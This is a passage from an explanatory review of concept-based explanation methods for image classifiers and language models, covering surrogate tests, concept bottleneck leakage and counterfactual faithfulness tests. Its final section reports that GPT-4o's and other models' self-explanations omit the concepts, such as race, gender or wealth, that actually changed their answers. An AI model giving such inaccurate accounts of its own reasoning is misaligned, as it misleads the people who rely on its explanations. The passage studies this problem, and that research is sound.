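ConceptSHAP's test gave random directions a higher score (97.6%) than the perfect explanation (9%). Its surrogate contains a small neural network with about a million weights, which has to be trained before each test. Random directions still carry some information about an image, and a trained surrogate can learn to use it, which makes the 97.6% less surprising. The 9% is harder to explain, because each concept's amount in the perfect explanation is already proportional to a class logit, apart from the constant. A well-trained surrogate should therefore have come close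 to the model, so the training probably failed. With a different training objective, agreement was about 6% for both the perfect and the fully random explanation. The score depends too much on the surrogate's training to be a reliable measure of the explanation.

ICE's test did notice random directions, but it gave a perfect score to random importances because it never uses them.

SURF passed the check, but its perfect score was guaranteed because its surrogate has the same form as the final layer, whose weights are the perfect explanation. So the check is good for finding bad measures, but a measure that passes could still have other faults.

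### How seven methods scored

Kumar and Ahuja, whose paper appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2026, then applied SURF to seven methods. Each method had to explain every output with five concepts. These are the results for the object classifier, which was about 95.6% accurate:

| Method | How it finds concepts | Probability error | Top-class agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Learns one set of directions for all classes | 0.195 | 99.2% |
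| HU-MCD | Finds groups of directions, using image segments | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | Finds groups of directions | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | Factorises activations | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | Factorises activations repeatedly | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | Learns directions that preserve accuracy | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | Factorises activations, allowing negative numbers | 0.932 | 0.2% |

Even the best method put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. Its error also varied by network and was 0.226 and 0.567 on two other object classifiers.

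The second task was to predict which attributes a face has. MCD did best, agreeing with the network on 96.6% of the attributes. The sparse autoencoder reached 81.9% and ICE 76.1%, while the other three methods tested did no better than chance. The third task was to estimate a person's age from a photograph, and only two methods were suitable for that network. The estimates from the sparse autoencoder's surrogate differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average, and those from CDISCO's by 32.6 years. The network's own estimates differed from the true ages by 5.14 years on average.

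Kumar and Ahuja give two reasons for the high errors. First, most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class. The concepts for "school bus" may describe buses well, but the surrogate must also give a sensible "school bus" score to a photograph of a piano, even though the method used no such photographs to find the concepts. Second, ICE, MCD and HU-MCD can account for the whole logit only by adding a remainder for whatever the concepts missed. Users can't interpret the remainder, so it can't be part of the explanation.

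### What a high error means

CRAFT's surrogate predicted the same top class as the network for 90.6% of images, but its probability error was about as high as that of the fully random explanation.

The likely cause is the scale of the surrogate's logits. Suppose the network gives its top class 89% and divides the rest equally among the other 100 classes. If the surrogate's logits are so close together that every class gets about 1%, the probability error is 0.88, even if the network's top class is still slightly ahead. CRAFT's importances measure shares of variation and were not designed to be multiplied by concept amounts and added up to a logit. MCD had an advantage because Kumar and Ahuja calculated its importances from the final layer's weights, which suit their surrogate. Some of CRAFT's error may therefore come more from the units of its importances than from the quality of its concepts.

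Scale probably doesn't explain all of the mismatch. The researchers also compared how the surrogate and the network ranked all 101 classes, which doesn't depend on the overall scale. On a measure where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, CRAFT scored 0.068 and the sparse autoencoder 0.366. But this measure is strict in another way, because it mostly reflects the order of classes that the network has all but ruled out.

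How much the error matters depends on how people use the explanation. If a report shows amounts and importances and implies that they add up to the decision, a high error means that they don't. If the report claims only that certain patterns were among the most important for the top class, SURF doesn't test that claim.

The linear formula is also a choice. It is easy to defend at the final layer, where the network computes a weighted sum, so a surrogate of the same form could in principle be exact. At earlier layers, the remaining computation is not a weighted sum, and Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge that SURF doesn't apply there. But the network has mostly recognised the object by the final layer, so an explanation with no error at that layer could still leave out how the network arrived at the concepts.

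The limit of five concepts was not the main problem for the weakest methods. ICE normally uses 10 concepts, and CRAFT and ACE use 25, so the researchers repeated the object test with increasing numbers of concepts. CRAFT, ICE, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of the two errors. MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off.

A low error alone doesn't make an explanation useful, either. The perfect explanation in the check, a copy of the final layer's weights, amounts to saying that the model labels the photograph a school bus because it scores highly for "school bus". Kumar and Ahuja recommend reporting SURF together with a study of whether people can understand the concepts.

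### Building the sum into the model

One response to these errors is to build a model whose output is a sum of concept contributions, rather than approximate an existing model. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues do this in FaCT by inserting a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 or 16,384 directions at one layer of an image classifier. The later layers receive only the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, so anything the concepts leave out cannot affect the decision.

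The layers themselves are of an unusual type called B-cos. An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant. A B-cos layer has no constant, and it reduces its output when the inputs point in a different direction from the weights. In a simple version, with weights $w$ of length 1 and inputs $x$, the output is

$$(w \cdot x) \times |\cos(w, x)|$$

For weights (1, 0) and inputs (3, 4), the first factor is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8. For these inputs, the layer is equivalent to a weighted sum with weights (0.6, 0). A stack of such layers therefore reduces to a single weighted sum for each image, and the logit splits exactly into one contribution per concept. In one photograph of a school bus, the concept "yellow" contributed 4.3% of the "school bus" logit.

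This satisfies the completeness test by construction, but a concept's exact contribution can differ from the effect of removing it, because the weights in the sum change with the image. In the numerical example, the second input contributes 0 to the output of 1.8, but reducing it from 4 to 0 raises the output to 3 because the inputs then line up with the weights.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore still needed a deletion test, despite its weaknesses. When they removed concepts in order of contribution, the logit and accuracy fell faster than when they ordered the concepts by older importance measures, including CRAFT's. At early layers, some of the drop came from a few concepts that were active in every image. The researchers suspect that these concepts represent average activations, which would mean that part of every explanation describes no specific feature. FaCT's contributions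 still did better than the older measures when these concepts were left in place.

Adding the autoencoder to the B-cos networks lowered their accuracy on ImageNet by less than three percentage points. All classes in FaCT share one set of concepts, which helps to explain mistakes. When FaCT labelled a basketball photograph "volleyball", the concepts for balls, jerseys, people in sports shirts and limbs contributed to both classes. CRAFT finds separate concepts for each class. For the same photograph, it gave both classes what looked like a "floor" concept, with no link between the two concepts.

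The researchers asked 38 volunteers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well they could make sense of each concept from the ten images in which it was most active. The volunteers found FaCT's concepts much more interpretable than the individual channels of an ordinary B-cos network. Highlighting the relevant pixels raised the ratings further, by about half a point for early layers. But the researchers show this comparison for concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without highlighting, and items selected for low scores tend to score higher when other people rate them. The volunteers also judged only whether the images had something recognisable in common. They didn't have to name the concepts correctly or use them to predict the model's decisions.

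Automatic naming gave mixed results. A labelling tool named the ball concept "balls" and the jersey concept "jerseys", but it named the sports-shirt concept "rugby" and the limbs concept "flexible". These were the best of three suggestions for each concept. FaCT's exact arithmetic does not prevent such naming errors.

### Starting from the names

FaCT also can't explain a classifier that someone already uses, because it replaces it. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, leave the classifier unchanged and choose the names first. Their method, language-anchored decomposition, has four steps:

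1. A language model proposes 25 visual concepts for a class, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for "cat".
2. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, estimates where each concept appears. The researchers draw a small red circle at one position after another and record how well each circled image matches the concept's name.
3. A factorisation keeps these scores fixed as the amounts and searches only for the patterns, so that each pattern belongs to a name from the start.
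4. For a new image, the patterns stay fixed, and the method calculates how much of each one best reproduces the classifier's activations.

The researchers tested the method on 500 ImageNet classes. They measured how well performance recovered as they inserted the top concepts, and how far it fell as they deleted them. Higher scores are better on both measures.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
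| Language-anchored decomposition | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 |

FACE is a factorisation method that also tries to preserve the classifier's predictions, but its concepts have no names. It also did better than the language-anchored method on deletion for photographs of scenes. On retinal photographs, the language-anchored method did better, scoring 0.954 to FACE's 0.863.

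When Akash and colleagues let the factorisation learn the amounts instead of taking them from CLIP, the deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507, while the classifier's predictions from the rebuilt activations stayed the same. They conclude that language steers the method towards patterns that matter to the classifier. The result suggests that CLIP's maps lead to better patterns, but it doesn't show whether the right words are necessary or any reasonable map of the image would do.

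These results rely on the kind of deletion test that Kumar and Ahuja reject, and on predictions from rebuilt activations, which they consider too generous. Users may also misread the percentages they see, which give each concept's share of the rebuilt activations rather than of the class score.

The vocabulary also limits what the explanation can show. A language model given only the name of a class will list the usual visual features of its members, and sometimes their background. It is unlikely to list a photographer's watermark. If the classifier relies on a watermark, the method has to express it through the listed concepts or leave it out, which may make the classifier seem more sensible than it is.

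Someone who receives named scores like these can at least check whether the scores respond to the right parts of an image. Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) propose such an audit in *ConceptSMILE*. They divided 40 retinal photographs into a few regions each, blacked out the regions in 50 different combinations, and recorded how the scores for "lesion", "blood vessels" and "optic disc" changed. The scores came from a medical image-segmentation model and a general model that answers questions about pictures.

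Neither model was better on every test. A set of decision trees, given which regions were blacked out, explained 85% of the variation in the segmentation model's score changes and 51% in the general model's. But the general model's "blood vessels" score responded more consistently to the loss of relevant regions, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.71 across four image collections. Its "lesion" score was less consistent, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.45. Adding a hospital logo to the images, which should have made no difference, changed much of the segmentation model's explanation for blood vessels.

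The audit tests the concept scores and doesn't involve a diagnosis, so it is evidence about whether the concepts are labelled correctly, not whether the model uses them to reach a diagnosis. Mollapour and colleagues acknowledge that the audit can't prove causation and that a retina with black patches may not be realistic. Unrealistic images also make other deletion tests hard to interpret.

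## Does a model built to decide through named concepts give its real reasons?

An explanation produced after training can misdescribe the network it is about. A concept bottleneck model seems to avoid this risk, because it has to compute its decision from its own explanation. The model consists of two functions. The first, $g$, turns an input $x$ into a list of concept scores, and the second, $f$, turns the scores into the output $\hat{y}$:

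$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

The output depends on the input only through the concept scores $g(x)$, so the explanation is complete, as the first section noted. The model also uses every score that has a non-zero weight, since changing that score changes the class score. It remains unclear whether each score tracks the concept it is named after.

Koh and colleagues found that bottleneck models lose little accuracy compared with ordinary networks. Besides their bird classifier, they built models that grade osteoarthritis from 0 to 3, using 36,369 knee X-rays and ten clinical concepts that radiologists also use to assign the grade, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The best bottleneck models had a root mean square error (a typical size of error) of 0.42 grades, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. On birds, the best bottleneck model chose the wrong species 19.9% of the time, compared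 with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

The concept scores were also fairly accurate, getting about 3% of bird attributes wrong. Linear classifiers applied to an ordinary network's activations, as in TCAV, got 9% wrong.

In a further test, Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds at test time. The ordinary network's error was 62.7%, and the bottleneck models' was 48–50%. They explain that many species share an attribute, so a model sees it against many backgrounds and is less likely to confuse it with any of them. This is some evidence that the scores track the birds rather than their surroundings, although the bottleneck models now got about 7% of the attributes wrong.

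### Training the two functions

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training. In independent training, $f$ learns to name the species from the attributes that people recorded, and it receives the scores of $g$ only at test time. In sequential training, $g$ learns first and $f$ then learns from the scores that $g$ produces, mistakes included. In joint training, both learn together by minimising a combined error:

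$$\text{error in the output} + \lambda \times \text{error in the concepts}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter. As it approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose "concepts" can be anything.

Joint training had the lowest error on birds, at 19.9%, compared with 24.0% for independent training and 24.3% for sequential training. According to Koh and colleagues, joint training lets the model refine its version of the concepts to predict better. This risks making the explanation misleading, because the concept labelled "yellow belly" may no longer match whether the bird has one.

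### Correcting a concept

If a radiologist notices that the model has mistaken an artefact in an X-ray for a bone spur, she can correct the bone-spur score, and $f$ will recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted scores with the values recorded in the dataset, most of which came from a single radiologist. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

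With all ten concepts corrected, the independent model did best. This makes sense because its $f$ had learned from true concept values. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) measured an error of only 0.16 for a predictor that receives all ten true values. The independent model becomes such a predictor when all ten concepts are corrected.

Corrections were more awkward on the bird photographs. In the sequential and joint models, $f$ receives each concept as a logit, and a probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite logit. The researchers therefore used the 95th percentile of the logits seen in training for "present" and the 5th for "absent". They corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and only where the photograph showed that part of the bird. Correcting several of these groups improved accuracy substantially.

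Koh and colleagues acknowledge that these bird results are optimistic. The results depend on the assumptions that experts never misjudge an attribute and that all birds of a species share the same attributes. To clean up noisy labels, the researchers took a majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, all crows were.

The vote also makes the low concept error weaker evidence. A model could recognise a crow by its overall shape, then report the attributes that crows have, and its attribute scores would be almost perfect even if it never used the wings. Margeloiu and colleagues found heatmaps consistent with this. The map for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" did not highlight the leg. They caution that heatmap methods may be poorly suited to concept scores. The knee X-rays don't have this problem,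 because each one has its own concept labels.

Corrections did not always help. When Koh and colleagues reduced $\lambda$ to 0.01 for a joint knee model, replacing its concept scores with the true concept values slightly increased the error. The model had learned to use its scores for something other than the named concepts.

### What the decimals can carry

Suppose that two species both have yellow bellies, and that the "yellow belly" score is 0.91 for the first and 0.97 for the second. Both scores correctly indicate a yellow belly. But the final classifier can still tell the species apart if it computes the second species' lead over the first as

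$$100 \times (\text{score} - 0.94)$$

The lead is −3 for a bird of the first species and +3 for a bird of the second, so the softmax function gives the right species a probability of 95% each time. An expert then correctly confirms that both birds have yellow bellies and sets both scores to 1. This erases the decimals that the classifier was using, so the lead becomes +6 for both birds, and the model gives the second species a probability of 99.8% each time.

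Leakage occurs when a concept's score carries information other than the named concept and the final classifier uses it. Joint training encourages leakage because moving a score from 0.94 to 0.91 or 0.97 barely changes the concept error but can correct the predicted species.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme case. The task is to say whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, but the only concepts are "4" and "5", and the dataset contains no 4s or 5s. The true value of both concepts is therefore always zero, which gives no information about the answer. Yet a classifier can predict the answer more accurately from "soft" concept scores, which can be decimals, than from "hard" scores, which can only be 0 or 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports the same effect on two artificial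 datasets with uninformative concepts. Accuracy was high with soft scores and fell to about 50% with hard ones, as it should with uninformative concepts.

These cases are artificial, but Margeloiu and colleagues found leakage in the knee X-rays too. They trained ten models, each with only one of the ten concepts, and compared each model with a predictor that received that concept's true value. The errors below are in grades, and each range covers the ten models.

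| Model | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Predictor with true concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With one concept, the joint model did nearly as well as with ten, and its best result matched the ordinary network of Koh and colleagues. The last row shows that no single clinical sign is that informative, so the score labelled as one sign must have carried much of what the network had learned about the grade.

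Sequential training has no such incentive, because $g$ learns the concepts before the grade is used. But for most concepts, the sequential model still did slightly better than the predictor with the true value, by up to 0.09, probably because decimals carry some information even when training doesn't encourage it. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that independent training may be the only one of the three methods that does what bottleneck models are meant to do.

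### A bottleneck that lets everything through

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the usual training never creates a bottleneck, whereas both studies above treat leakage as something that can go wrong with one. The training requires each score to contain enough information to predict its concept, but allows it to contain other information too. In the worst case, a single score could encode the whole photograph and still meet the requirement.

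They measured leakage by leaving some known properties of the images off the concept list. They then tested how much the scores reveal about such a property $n$ beyond what the true concepts $c$ reveal:

$$\frac{H(n \mid c) - H(n \mid c, z)}{H(n)}$$

Here $z$ stands for the scores and $H$ for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the uncertainty about floor colour is 2 bits at first, 1.5 bits given the true concepts, and 1.1 bits given both those concepts and the scores, the leakage is (1.5 − 1.1) / 2, or 20%.

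Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a penalty during training. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty depends on how far the score's logit is from a fixed target, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Scores of 0.91 and 0.97 correspond to logits of about 2.3 and 3.5. The penalty pulls both towards 3, so the difference that revealed the species shrinks. Corrections also become simpler, because "present" now has a definite value.

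The table compares an ordinary network, a standard bottleneck model and a minimal one with the strongest penalty tested.

| Images | Leakage: ordinary | Leakage: standard | Leakage: minimal | Accuracy: standard | Accuracy: minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D (artificial scenes) | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
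| Birds | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The first row is the clearest evidence of leakage. The task was to name an object's shape, while the concepts covered other properties of the scene. Two variants that pass only hard values to the final classifier got 29.7%, so the concepts contain little information about the shape. To get 100%, the standard model must have used information that its concepts don't describe. Its scores even revealed the orientation of the scene, which was irrelevant to the task.

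The penalty made less difference on photographs. There was little leakage to remove on birds and animals, and on CIFAR-10 even the strongest penalty removed hardly any. The low figure for birds may partly be due to how leakage was measured. Attributes go together in a species, so the listed ones leave little for the scores to reveal about the unlisted ones. The measure also covers only the unlisted attributes, so it could miss other information about the species contained in a score.

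Correcting several concepts at once sometimes increased the standard model's error, as in the yellow-belly example, while the hard-value variants were less prone to this. On the animal photographs, where leakage was low, corrections worked about equally well for all the models, as one would expect if leakage spoils corrections. Koh and colleagues had found that corrections helped on birds, but they used the full set of 112 attributes. Almudévar and colleagues used 12 of 27 attribute groups, which left out more useful information that could leak into the concept values.

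The minimal model's lower accuracy is not necessarily a fault, because a model that uses only the listed concepts has to make mistakes if those concepts don't determine the answer. Almudévar and colleagues therefore interpret the drop as a sign that the model relies less on unlisted information. A hospital, however, would have to choose between an explanation that gives the model's real reasons and a more accurate diagnosis, unless someone could find better concepts.

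### Adding a bottleneck to a finished network

Few datasets have labels for 112 attributes. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model reduces the work by keeping an existing network fixed. Developers learn one weighted sum of the network's activations for each concept, then train a final classifier on these sums. They take the concept labels from another labelled image set or from a model such as CLIP.

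Schmalwasser and colleagues examined whether these sums represent the concepts they are named after. As the first section explained, a classifier can reach full accuracy even with random sums. A small example shows how. Take again the bird classifier with one activation for belly colour and one for the kind of branch, whose class score is three times the branch activation. Someone defines two "concepts" with arbitrary weights:

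$$\text{"yellow belly"} = 0.6 \times \text{belly} + 0.8 \times \text{branch}$$

$$\text{"black crown"} = 0.8 \times \text{belly} - 0.6 \times \text{branch}$$

If the final classifier learns weights of 2.4 and −1.8 for these two, the belly terms cancel:

$$2.4 \times \text{"yellow belly"} - 1.8 \times \text{"black crown"} = 3 \times \text{branch}$$

The new model makes exactly the same decisions as the old one. A reader would conclude that a yellow belly counts in favour of the species and a black crown counts against it, although the model's decision depends only on the branch.

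Real networks have far more activations, but these activations tend to vary together. Schmalwasser and colleagues draw on a mathematical result about random sums of points that lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface. The number of sums needed to preserve the distances between such points grows in proportion to the surface's number of dimensions, but only with the logarithm of the number of activations. If a network's activations lie on or near such a surface, a modest number of random concepts can keep nearly all the information in them.

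The researchers tested this by using fixed random sums as concepts and training only the final classifier. As they added random concepts, accuracy approached that of the original network on birds, on two sets of small photographs and on the artificial Elements images. Post-hoc models with real concept names did only slightly better than random ones of the same size. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the named scores are right, although these results don't prove them wrong.

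### Taking away the classifier's freedom

A better test is to replace the trained final classifier with one that cannot adapt. Schmalwasser and colleagues did this with Elements, whose classes follow a known rule in which "red", "striped" and "square" make a "red striped square". A classifier that applies this rule can succeed only if each score measures the concept it is named after. Guessing would be right about 3% of the time (1 in 36).

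| Source of the concept scores | Concept accuracy | Trained classifier | True rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of image as the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Unlike images, such as abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% of labels randomly wrong | 98% | 100% | 98% |
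| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier was almost perfect in every row because it learned to decode whatever information the scores contained. But the true rule was right 21% of the time with concepts learned from unlike images, and did barely better than chance with labels from Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects described in words.

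Concept accuracy didn't predict these results well. The second row has the lower concept accuracy, 70%, but the true rule still worked. The concept directions in that row were nearly the same as those learned from the task images, with a cosine similarity of 0.97, so the error was probably in the threshold between "absent" and "present". Grounding DINO shows the opposite pattern, because it rarely detected the concepts in these images. Scoring almost every concept as "absent" is usually right, since any one image lacks most of them, but it doesn't help identify which concepts are present.

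Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute Grounding DINO's trouble partly to the test, because the model was trained on natural photographs and had to label geometric shapes on a white background. The 4% therefore shows how badly a bottleneck can fail without anyone noticing, but it doesn't measure how well Grounding DINO labels birds.

### Images from somewhere else

A striped pattern that fills a picture can produce very different activations from a small striped square on a white background. A rule that recognises stripes in the first kind of image may therefore fail on the second, even though "striped" means the same thing in both. Ramaswamy and colleagues found something similar when two datasets gave nearly perpendicular directions for the same concept.

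Schmalwasser and colleagues estimate the risk with a result from research on transferring models between datasets. With terms for sample size and for the best achievable rule left out, it is

$$\text{error on the task} \le \text{error on the other images} + \tfrac{1}{2}d, \qquad d \approx 2(1 - 2\varepsilon)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate of a classifier that uses activations to distinguish the two sets of images. If the classifier does no better than chance, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and $d$ is zero, so the concepts should transfer. If it is wrong only 5% of the time, $d$ is 1.8, and the formula allows the concept error to grow by up to 90 percentage points.

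A limit that loose is a poor guide to how large the error will be. But the correlation between $d$ and the actual extra error was above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 in a comparison between bird photographs and a general set of labelled images. The estimate is most useful for choosing between candidate datasets, and it requires no concept labels for the images in the task.

### Mistakes that form a pattern

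Machine-made labels let developers use the task's own images, but the labels contain mistakes, and the kind of mistake matters as well as the number. If a labelling model marks "boat" whenever it detects water, the network can predict those labels from activations that already respond to water. The "boat" score it learns then measures the presence of water.

If the mistakes are random, no activation indicates which labels are wrong, so the network can't learn the mistakes. With a quarter of labels flipped at random, 75% of photographs with a boat are still labelled "boat", as are 25% of those without one. The best estimate of the probability that a photograph is labelled "boat" moves closer to 50%, but stays above it when there is a boat and below it when there isn't. In the experiment, concepts learned from such labels were 98% accurate.

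Schmalwasser and colleagues derive a condition for when wrong labels do no harm. For every concept and every activation $a_j$,

$$\text{average of } (\text{machine label} - \text{true label}) \times a_j = 0$$

Perfect labels satisfy this because every difference is zero. Imperfect labels also satisfy it if their mistakes have no systematic relation to the activations. The researchers propose measuring both the size of the mistakes and their correlation with the activations.

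The correlation alone would be a poor guide to choosing a labeller. Its average on Elements was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, which favours Grounding DINO, but Grounding DINO had by far the worst result with the true rule. Both measurements also require true labels for at least some images, which people who resort to machine-made labels usually don't have.

### Attempts at repair

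The simplest remedy for leakage is to round every score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the final classifier. This removes the difference between 0.91 and 0.97, and it worked on the artificial datasets with uninformative concepts. But it also lowers accuracy. In tests by Almudévar and colleagues, the two hard-value variants got 68.9% and 62.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 73.8% for the standard model.

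Mahinpei and colleagues warn that leakage may remain a problem whatever form the concepts take. For example, a jointly trained model could mark "long bill" as present for every bird of one species, regardless of what its bill looks like. The value would be exactly 1, but it would encode the species rather than the length of the bill. This kind of leakage causes concept errors that someone can catch by comparing the scores with the photographs.

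Some researchers see a use for leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that if soft scores predict the answer better than hard ones, the concept list may be unsuitable for the task, and developers should look for better concepts. The title of *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) also indicates that researchers dispute whether leakage is a defect. Leakage need not matter to someone who only wants accurate predictions, but it affects anyone who reads the weights as reasons or corrects a score.

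Researchers have also developed measures that detect leakage without a list of the missing properties. One checks whether two scores are more strongly related than the concepts they are named after. If so, this suggests that the scores share some other information. Across the five datasets of Almudévar and colleagues, this measure's rank correlation with their direct measure of leakage was between 0.66 and 0.90.

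Low measured leakage is still not evidence that the labels are right. Schmalwasser and colleagues used NICC to measure leakage in their post-hoc models on Elements. It was 0.56 for the model with perfectly accurate concepts and 0.41 for the one that had learned from dissimilar images. Although the first model's concept scores matched their labels, its final classifier also used extra information in them. The second model had less measured leakage but less accurate labels, so an auditor would have to check both leakage and label accuracy.

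Another approach is to limit how many concepts may count towards a decision. Random concepts work only in large numbers, and a classifier that can use only five of them is unlikely to recover all the activations. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* reports an average accuracy of 71.08% on four benchmarks with a limit of five concepts, 2.48 points above the best earlier method, VLG-CBM. Its model also computes concept scores for each class name and chooses the class whose scores best match the image's, so it has no final classifier that could learn to decode leaked information.

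But limiting the number of scores is not enough. In the single-concept knee models, one jointly trained score carried almost as much information as ten. The way developers collect concept labels can also add information about the class to the scores. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that VLG-CBM's labels depend on the class of the image. The multimodal model has a similar step, in which an object detector searches each training image only for the concepts listed for that image's class. If "yellow belly" isn't on a species' list, a bird of that species gets the label "absent" even if its belly is bright yellow. The score can then come to mean "yellow belly, in a species that has it on the list".

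De Santis and colleagues take the concepts from the network. They argue that concepts chosen in advance may be too weak for the task or impossible to learn from the available images, and that leakage then makes up for what the concepts lack. Their method first trains a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a trained network. GPT-4.1, a multimodal model from OpenAI, then proposes a name for each feature based on ten images that activate the feature strongly and ten that don't. The researchers instruct it not to use class names.

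The researchers train a new score for each named concept, whereas FaCT uses the features directly as the bottleneck. They do this because a name like "striped wing" is only a guess about what a feature responds to, and they consider such guesses hard to verify. For each concept, GPT-4.1 marks whether it is present in about 1,000 images, half of which activate the feature, and the researchers train the score on these labels. They spread the images across classes so that a concept is less likely to become a stand-in for a class. A final classifier then bases each decision on a small number of the scores.

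De Santis and colleagues report that the resulting models were consistently more accurate than earlier bottleneck models that used equally few concepts, and also predicted their concepts better. This suggests that part of the accuracy gap came from poorly chosen concepts. But the explanations describe the new model's decisions, and the original network may combine its features differently. GPT-4.1 also labels both the training and test images, guided by examples of the feature's strongest activations, so a systematic mistake could appear in both sets and make a mislabelled concept look accurate. Checking for this would require independent labels for a sample of the images.

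## Do the concepts cited for a language model's answer actually change it?

When a language model explains its own answer, it gives its reasons in ordinary words, so readers don't have to guess what a direction or a score stands for. But those reasons may not have affected the answer. This is easier to test with text than with photographs, because changing "man" to "woman" in a question produces another normal question, whereas removing a yellow belly from a picture leaves a hole.

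### An effect and a citation rate

The test compares a model's answers to a question with its answers to a counterfactual, a version of the question with one concept changed. Matton and colleagues compute two numbers for each concept.

The causal concept effect is how much the model's answers change. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the researchers ask it many times and compare the shares of each answer. If $p(y)$ is the share of answer $y$ to the original question and $p'(y)$ is its share for the counterfactual, the effect is

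$$\sum_y p'(y)\,\ln\frac{p'(y)}{p(y)}$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the shares stay the same and has no upper limit. If a concept has several alternative values, the researchers average over them.

In the nursing example from the first section, GPT-3.5 preferred the woman 74% of the time, and still did 70% of the time after the researchers swapped the genders. The share of candidate A, who changed from a man to a woman, therefore rose from 26% to 70%, and the effect of gender is

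$$0.70 \ln\frac{0.70}{0.26} + 0.30 \ln\frac{0.30}{0.74} \approx 0.69 - 0.27 = 0.42$$

The citation rate is the share of explanations that imply the concept influenced the answer. An explanation that mentions gender only to set it aside doesn't count. In the nursing example, the rate for gender was 0%.

The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the two numbers across all of its concepts. It is close to 1 if explanations mostly cite the concepts with the largest effects, and negative if they mostly cite the ones that mattered less. For example, one question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. One asks for help with the measurements, the other checks the oven, and the model has to say who is "generally incompetent". These are the results for GPT-4o:

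| Concept | Effect | Cited |
|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0% |

The correlation between these two columns is −0.5. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because they estimate the scores for all the questions together, which pulls unusual values towards the average.

### What the first tests found

Matton and colleagues used 30 questions about social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, and collected 50 responses to each version of each question. GPT-4o listed the concepts, wrote the counterfactuals and judged which concepts each explanation cited. These are the average scores, with 90% credible intervals:

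| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 0.75 (0.42–1.00) | 0.56 (0.24–0.86) | 0.62 (0.28–0.91) |
| Medical | 0.50 (0.18–0.77) | 0.34 (0.05–0.65) | 0.30 (0.01–0.59) |

The oldest model scored highest on both tasks, but the intervals overlap so much that this ranking is tentative.

Most of the social-bias questions are deliberately ambiguous and include weak evidence that a model could use to rationalise a biased answer. Five of the 30 have a clear answer. For example, one asks who stayed in the car, which the text states. All three models scored 0.95 on these five. The lower averages therefore apply to explanations for questions that make rationalising easy, not to explanations for questions in general.

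GPT-4o's low score was partly due to its caution. In one question, a Black man fidgets with his pockets and a White woman asks about prices, and the model has to say who was trying to buy drugs. GPT-4o usually said that it couldn't answer, and it chose the person asking about prices only 8% of the time. When the researchers removed race and gender from the question, it did so 95% of the time. Matton and colleagues think safety training is a likely cause of this caution. Few people would object to the caution, but GPT-4o's explanations misstated the reason for it by never acknowledging that the mention of race or gender had made the model hold back.

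Adding an instruction to avoid stereotypes did not make the explanations more faithful. The faithfulness scores of GPT-4o and Claude barely changed, and GPT-3.5's fell from 0.75 to 0.61.

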